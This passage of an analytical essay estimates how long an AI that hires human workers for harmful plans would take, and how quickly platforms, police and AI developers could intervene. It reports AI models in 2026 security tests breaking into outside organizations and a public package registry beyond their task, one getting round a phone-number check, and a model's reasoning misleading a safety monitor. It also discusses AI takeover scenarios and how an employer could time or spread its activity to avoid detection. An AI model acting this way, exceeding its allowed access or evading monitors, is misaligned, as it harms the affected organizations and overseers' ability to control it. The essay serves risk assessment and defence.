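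Illegal work did not take longer to staff than legal work. Lawful jobs often come with notice periods, contracts and permits, and arsonists need none of these. Danger to other people seems to slow recruitment more than illegality does. Dylan Earl found a crew for an empty warehouse within days, but after 19 days he still had none ready for the attacks in Mayfair, where people lived above the targets. (His recruiter's caution also played a part.)

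It probably takes time to trust a worker who has to look after something valuable. Chapman looked after other people's laptops, and her hiring took the longest of any in the table. A courier who carries one parcel needs much less trust.

The cases provide the least evidence about hiring skilled people. Nearly all the people hired did things that most adults can do without training, such as withdrawing cash, plugging in a laptop or starting a fire. The cash machine thefts also required someone who could break into a card processor, but the organizers supplied that rare skill themselves, and the break-in takes two to eighteen months. None of the cases involved hiring a virologist or a chemical engineer for a secret project, so hiring times of a few hours or days may not apply to a plan that needs one.

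### Successive hires and failures

Hired workers may refuse, fail to turn up or do the job badly. Suppose a plan needs k jobs in succession. Each attempt at a job takes time m and fails with probability p, and after a failure the employer hires someone else. If two attempts in three fail, a job takes three attempts on average. In general it takes 1/(1 − p) attempts, so:

**expected time = k × m / (1 − p)**

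For jobs that take one day per attempt, this gives:

| Share of attempts that fail | One job | Five jobs in succession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 5 days |
| One third | 1.5 days | 7.5 days |
| Two thirds | 3 days | 15 days |
| Nine tenths | 10 days | 50 days |

If the first job post is the first signal and the harm follows the last job, the expected time is also the expected response window. The margin is then:

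**expected margin = k × m / (1 − p) − (detection lag + response lag)**

A platform that takes three days to notice a problem and close the account would be two days too late to stop a single reliable worker. It would have two days to spare if the job needed five reliable workers in succession, and 12 days if two thirds of the attempts failed. The London police took 21 days to arrest Earl, which would be too slow in all three cases.

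These are averages, and a lucky employer can do better. Even if two thirds of attempts fail, one plan in 243 will get through all five jobs without a failure.

Jobs that run at the same time take as long as the slowest of them. If the five jobs do not depend on one another and the employer replaces every failed worker the next day, the last job succeeds after about six days on average. That is twice as long as a single job takes, but much less than the 15 days the five would take one after another.

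When jobs must happen in succession, an employer can save time by hiring five people for each job, since only one of them has to succeed. All five fail about 13% of the time, so the plan takes 5.8 days on average instead of 15. But it involves about 29 people instead of 15.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, that replacements are available and that the employer notices each failure within time m. AI employers have had trouble noticing failures in time, as Luna's incomplete lateness records and the lobster video showed. An agent that waits two days for a courier who never set off loses those two days as well.

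### Workers who report

Every additional worker is another person who might call the police or alert the platform. If each of n workers does so independently with probability q, the chance of at least one report is:

**1 − (1 − q)^n**

If each worker has a 2% chance of reporting the employer (q = 2%), the chance of at least one report is about 64% with 50 workers (n = 50). A report becomes more likely than not at 35 workers. In the plan with five jobs, hiring backups saves time but increases the number of workers from 15 to 29, which raises the chance of a report from 26% to 44%.

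The 2% is an illustration, because nobody has measured how often hired people report their employers. The true figure may be lower for people who know they are breaking the law and would incriminate themselves by reporting. At 0.2%, the chance of at least one report would be below 10% even with 50 workers.

A report also has to arrive before the harm, and the recipient has to act on it. If the 50 workers start one after another, the report may come from the fiftieth, after the other 49 have started.

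Independence is the weakest assumption, especially for unwitting workers. A task that looks harmless to one of them will probably look harmless to the others. Suppose the tasks look suspicious in one plan out of five, where each worker has a 10% chance of reporting, and nobody has anything to report in the other four. The average worker still reports 2% of the time. But the chance of at least one report, across all plans, is now about 20% with 50 workers, and adding more workers cannot raise it above 20%.

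Workers can also influence one another. A news story about a strange job might prompt a dozen of them to call the police on the same day. Friends who recruited each other might agree to keep quiet.

Joshua Krook, who devised the example of an attack split into five legal errands, suggests in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the law could require workers to take reasonable care when an AI hires them. Someone asked to accept a huge transfer of money, for example, would have to ask questions first. This could raise q for tasks that look wrong, but someone sent to buy a backpack would have nothing to ask about. Krook also suggests strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, for workers who take commonly known risks. That might make people more careful before accepting a job, but it would also give anyone who became suspicious afterward a reason to stay silent.

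### The case for a short window, or none

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how an AI might take over the world in phases. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the argument, the AI first prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, "pretends to be nice" and escapes human control if necessary. It acts openly only after that. If an AI did all its hiring during the secret phase, for purposes that looked harmless, defenders might have no sign of a threat until the harm began.

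The February 2013 theft also involved months of hidden preparation before a few hours of action. Other secret preparations left more traces, such as Wagner's advertisements and Chapman's TikTok video.

Those traces did not lead to a quick response, so they are only weak evidence against Bostrom. His argument also assumes an AI with abilities that no employer in the table had. Its "superpowers", which include making money to fund the takeover, are supposed to exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. The cases can't show whether an AI like that could hide a large workforce.

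Yudkowsky (2008) describes a scenario that needs almost no workforce. As retold in the forum post *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, the AI works out how to design proteins for chosen purposes and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, some within 72 hours. It needs at least one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into helping with the deliveries. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week, and he thought a smarter mind would find a better way.

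The hiring is the most believable part. Many employers in the table had more help than one person who accepts parcels and follows instructions, and Chapman did much the same work for three years. The laboratory work is much more doubtful because it would have to succeed almost at the first attempt. If nine attempts in ten failed, a one-week plan would take about ten weeks. The table contains no comparable work from which to estimate the failure rate.

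Yudkowsky considers an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person. Even this AI has to wait for the laboratory and the courier, and deliveries take up much of the time in his scenario.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* makes a different case, which does not depend on speed. In one of its scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent hires people to set up a company and organize meetings for an illegal pyramid scheme. This takes weeks, and the user finds out only once the scheme is running.

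In another scenario, the user's agent directs other agents, each with its own workers. Krook compares this structure to terrorist cells, because people in one branch may know nothing about the others. A defender who questioned every worker in one branch might still not discover the plan.

Krook also examines whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would be liable in each of five scenarios. Only one of these 20 combinations leads to clear criminal liability, when a user deliberately orders a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine there is none. If the user uses a false identity, the worker may be the only person the police can identify.

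In the Leyton case, arresting Earl was enough to stop the Mayfair attacks because he was the crew's only known link to Wagner. An AI that hired every worker directly would have no such intermediary, so the police could arrest one worker after another without stopping the next attack.

### The case for a longer window

In 2025 the US think tank RAND published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the findings in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. His team initially hypothesized that no scenario would conclusively make AI an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and dispersed. They concluded that an AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons. They could not rule out a combination of engineered diseases or the mass production of very powerful greenhouse gases, but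 thought either would be immensely difficult.

Vermeer lists four requirements for such an AI. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, and be able to keep operating without human support. It would also have to hide its actions long enough to succeed while persuading people to help.

The greenhouse gas plan would be hard to hide because it requires a few hundred million tons of gas, somewhat less than the weight of plastic the world produces in a year. If it took 100,000 workers, and each independently had a one in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be above 99.9%. But the workers might all believe they were making a refrigerant, in which case monitoring the atmosphere would be more useful than waiting for a report.

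Chapman's case shows that a scheme with hundreds of victims can stay hidden for three years. But the scheme used one house and a few helpers, so it is weak evidence that an industry could be hidden. Vermeer's argument doesn't imply that defenders have much time to prevent smaller harms, because an AI that fails to meet all four conditions for extinction could still have someone burn down a warehouse within days.

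The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would not have to hurry, because people who had lost control would probably not regain it. The AI could invent a reason to ask a small part of the population to make weapons. In terms of the margin, the response window might be centuries, but the response lag would have no end. A long project helps defenders only while they can still close an account or make an arrest, as every defender in the table could.

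Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal" technology whose effects will take time. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their main idea that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable AI and its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. The need to hire workers would be one of those points.

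The argument about slow adoption is made more cautiously for crime than for jobs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organizations adopt a technology. An agent that wants a parcel moved does not have to wait for a company to redesign its workflow. But the paper notes that a biological attack would still require materials, specialized equipment and practical know-how. It recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an AI was involved.

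This directly answers Yudkowsky's scenario, because a laboratory that takes 72 hours to fill an order can refuse it at any point during that time. If software checked the sequence when the order arrived, detection and response might take minutes, leaving almost three days before the DNA left the building. The main uncertainty is whether the software would detect the danger, since a protein that nobody has made before may not resemble anything on a list of known threats.

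The cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there are many points at which to intervene, but defenders mostly did not use them, least of all in Chapman's case. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the US government is good at the coordination their approach requires. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also finds that governments have no common framework for analyzing incidents in which AI systems escape human oversight, and that experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to them. An agency that received an early warning might therefore take longer to recognize it.

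### What an AI employer changes

In every case, some of the hiring time goes to the employer's own work, such as writing messages and choosing applicants. The rest is the time the worker takes to read the message, decide, travel and do the job. An AI employer can cut its own part to almost nothing, but the total time saved depends on how large that part was.

If GPT-4 had answered instantly, the TaskRabbit test would have taken seven minutes instead of 16, or 2.3 times as fast. Chipotle's AI assistant made hiring three times as fast. Two cases don't establish a general rate, but they suggest that hiring would speed up by a much smaller factor than thinking.

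An AI also does not need to sleep. In the security tests where Anthropic's models broke into outside companies' systems, each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. A human organizer would need a second person to share the work of answering applicants for 34 hours.

Shops, couriers and many defenders would still keep their usual hours. A weekend slowed the response at LevelBlue's client, and the late hour may have done the same at Bank Muscat. An employer that works around the clock can more easily choose hours when workers are available but the people who might intervene are not. Some platforms and banks could remove this advantage by letting software block suspicious activity at night.

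Running many recruiters at once may be the most important change. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no more capable than people could still be a threat if there were enough of them to rival humanity in numbers and resources. A thousand copies could hold a thousand conversations and hire backups for every job. This shortens work that can be done in parallel, but five jobs that each depend on the one before still have to be done in order.

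More recruiters would also leave more traces, such as the rapid posting that suggested software was behind one RentAHuman account. An AI could spread its posts over many accounts, as the people Europol identified seem to have done, but each account would have to pass any identity check the platform required. The AI would also have to keep track of what every copy had agreed to, the kind of task that overwhelmed Andon Labs' agent Vendo.

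Many human recruiters work through acquaintances. Nii Mensah joined the Leyton attack because a friend from college asked him, and a stranger's message might not have persuaded him. An AI could write to far more strangers than a human could, which would make up for some refusals, but each additional message might go to someone who reports it.

An AI employer would also face reluctant workers. Repeated messages, for example, did not change the mind of the reporter who had refused to deliver flowers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that an AI can combine payment with persuasion, and cites Jaswant Singh Chail, whose chatbot companion encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail was already intent on the attack and had a mental illness, so his case is stronger evidence that a chatbot can encourage someone than that it can persuade a reluctant courier.

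An AI acting alone would also need money or an account to hire through most platforms. Krook assumes that a user supplies a card or login details. In one of the security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried and failed to get funds for a phone number, which it wanted so that it could register an email address. It then found a free email provider that would let it register without a phone number. Finding people to work unpaid is harder, but the Leyton crew acted on only a promise of payment.

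### AI developers as a fourth watcher

The company that runs an AI model may be able to see a whole plan, while platforms, payment providers and authorities usually see only part of it. If one agent ordered Krook's five errands, each worker would know about one, but the agent's transcript (the record of its reasoning and actions) would contain all five.

A developer can use this advantage only if it looks at the transcripts in time. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The models had been told to find hidden information on a fictional company's computers.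 They had also been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

None of the models hired anyone, but the incidents are still useful because Anthropic published dates, including those of a fourth intrusion in its September 2026 assessment.

| Who could have noticed | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI, a public library of software packages | Removed a malicious package that Claude had uploaded | About 1 hour |
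| Anthropic | Found three intrusions on July 24, the earliest from April | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic | Found a fourth intrusion, from January, in August | 6 to 8 months |
| Two of the first three organizations | Learned of the intrusions from Anthropic | Had not noticed by July 27 |

Most of Anthropic's delay in detecting the intrusions passed before anyone looked for them. Once the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs, it found three intrusions by the next day. It missed a fourth because its first search left out some transcripts, and found it while gathering files for an outside investigation by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to select 9.2 million (just under 2%) for Claude to review. It found no other cases as serious as these four.

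The models never tried to conceal what they had done, so an AI that hid its plans might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The response was quick by comparison. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem, and four days later it told its testing partner what had happened. But the runs had ended long before. Stopping one in progress would have required a person or a program to watch it live.

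PyPI's automatic removal was far faster but still came too late to prevent harm. In the roughly one hour before the package was removed, 15 systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from that system to get into the company's database. A response within an hour might have been soon enough to stop an unwitting worker on a three-hour errand.

These detection lags may overstate how long a developer would take to notice a customer's agent hiring people for a crime, because the tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses for its public models. The company found that one of those safeguards, the cybersecurity filter on Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three main incidents. But a filter trained to recognize hacking might not flag a request for a van.

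Monitors that read a model's reasoning could catch more, but the model can mislead them. One monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the PyPI incident because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as a simulation. An agent that had convinced itself an errand had a harmless explanation might mislead a monitor in the same way.

Developers catch some criminal customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, influence campaigns and surveillance. The company also shared information with the authorities where it thought this appropriate. As with Europol's arrests, though, the disruption may come after an operation's first harmful act.

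A criminal can also avoid the developer by running a model with downloadable weights on a private computer. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay estimates that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the best. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also points out that a group of agents may come from several developers. If one company's agent looked up the stadium and another's rented the storage space, each developer would see as little of the plan as the workers did.
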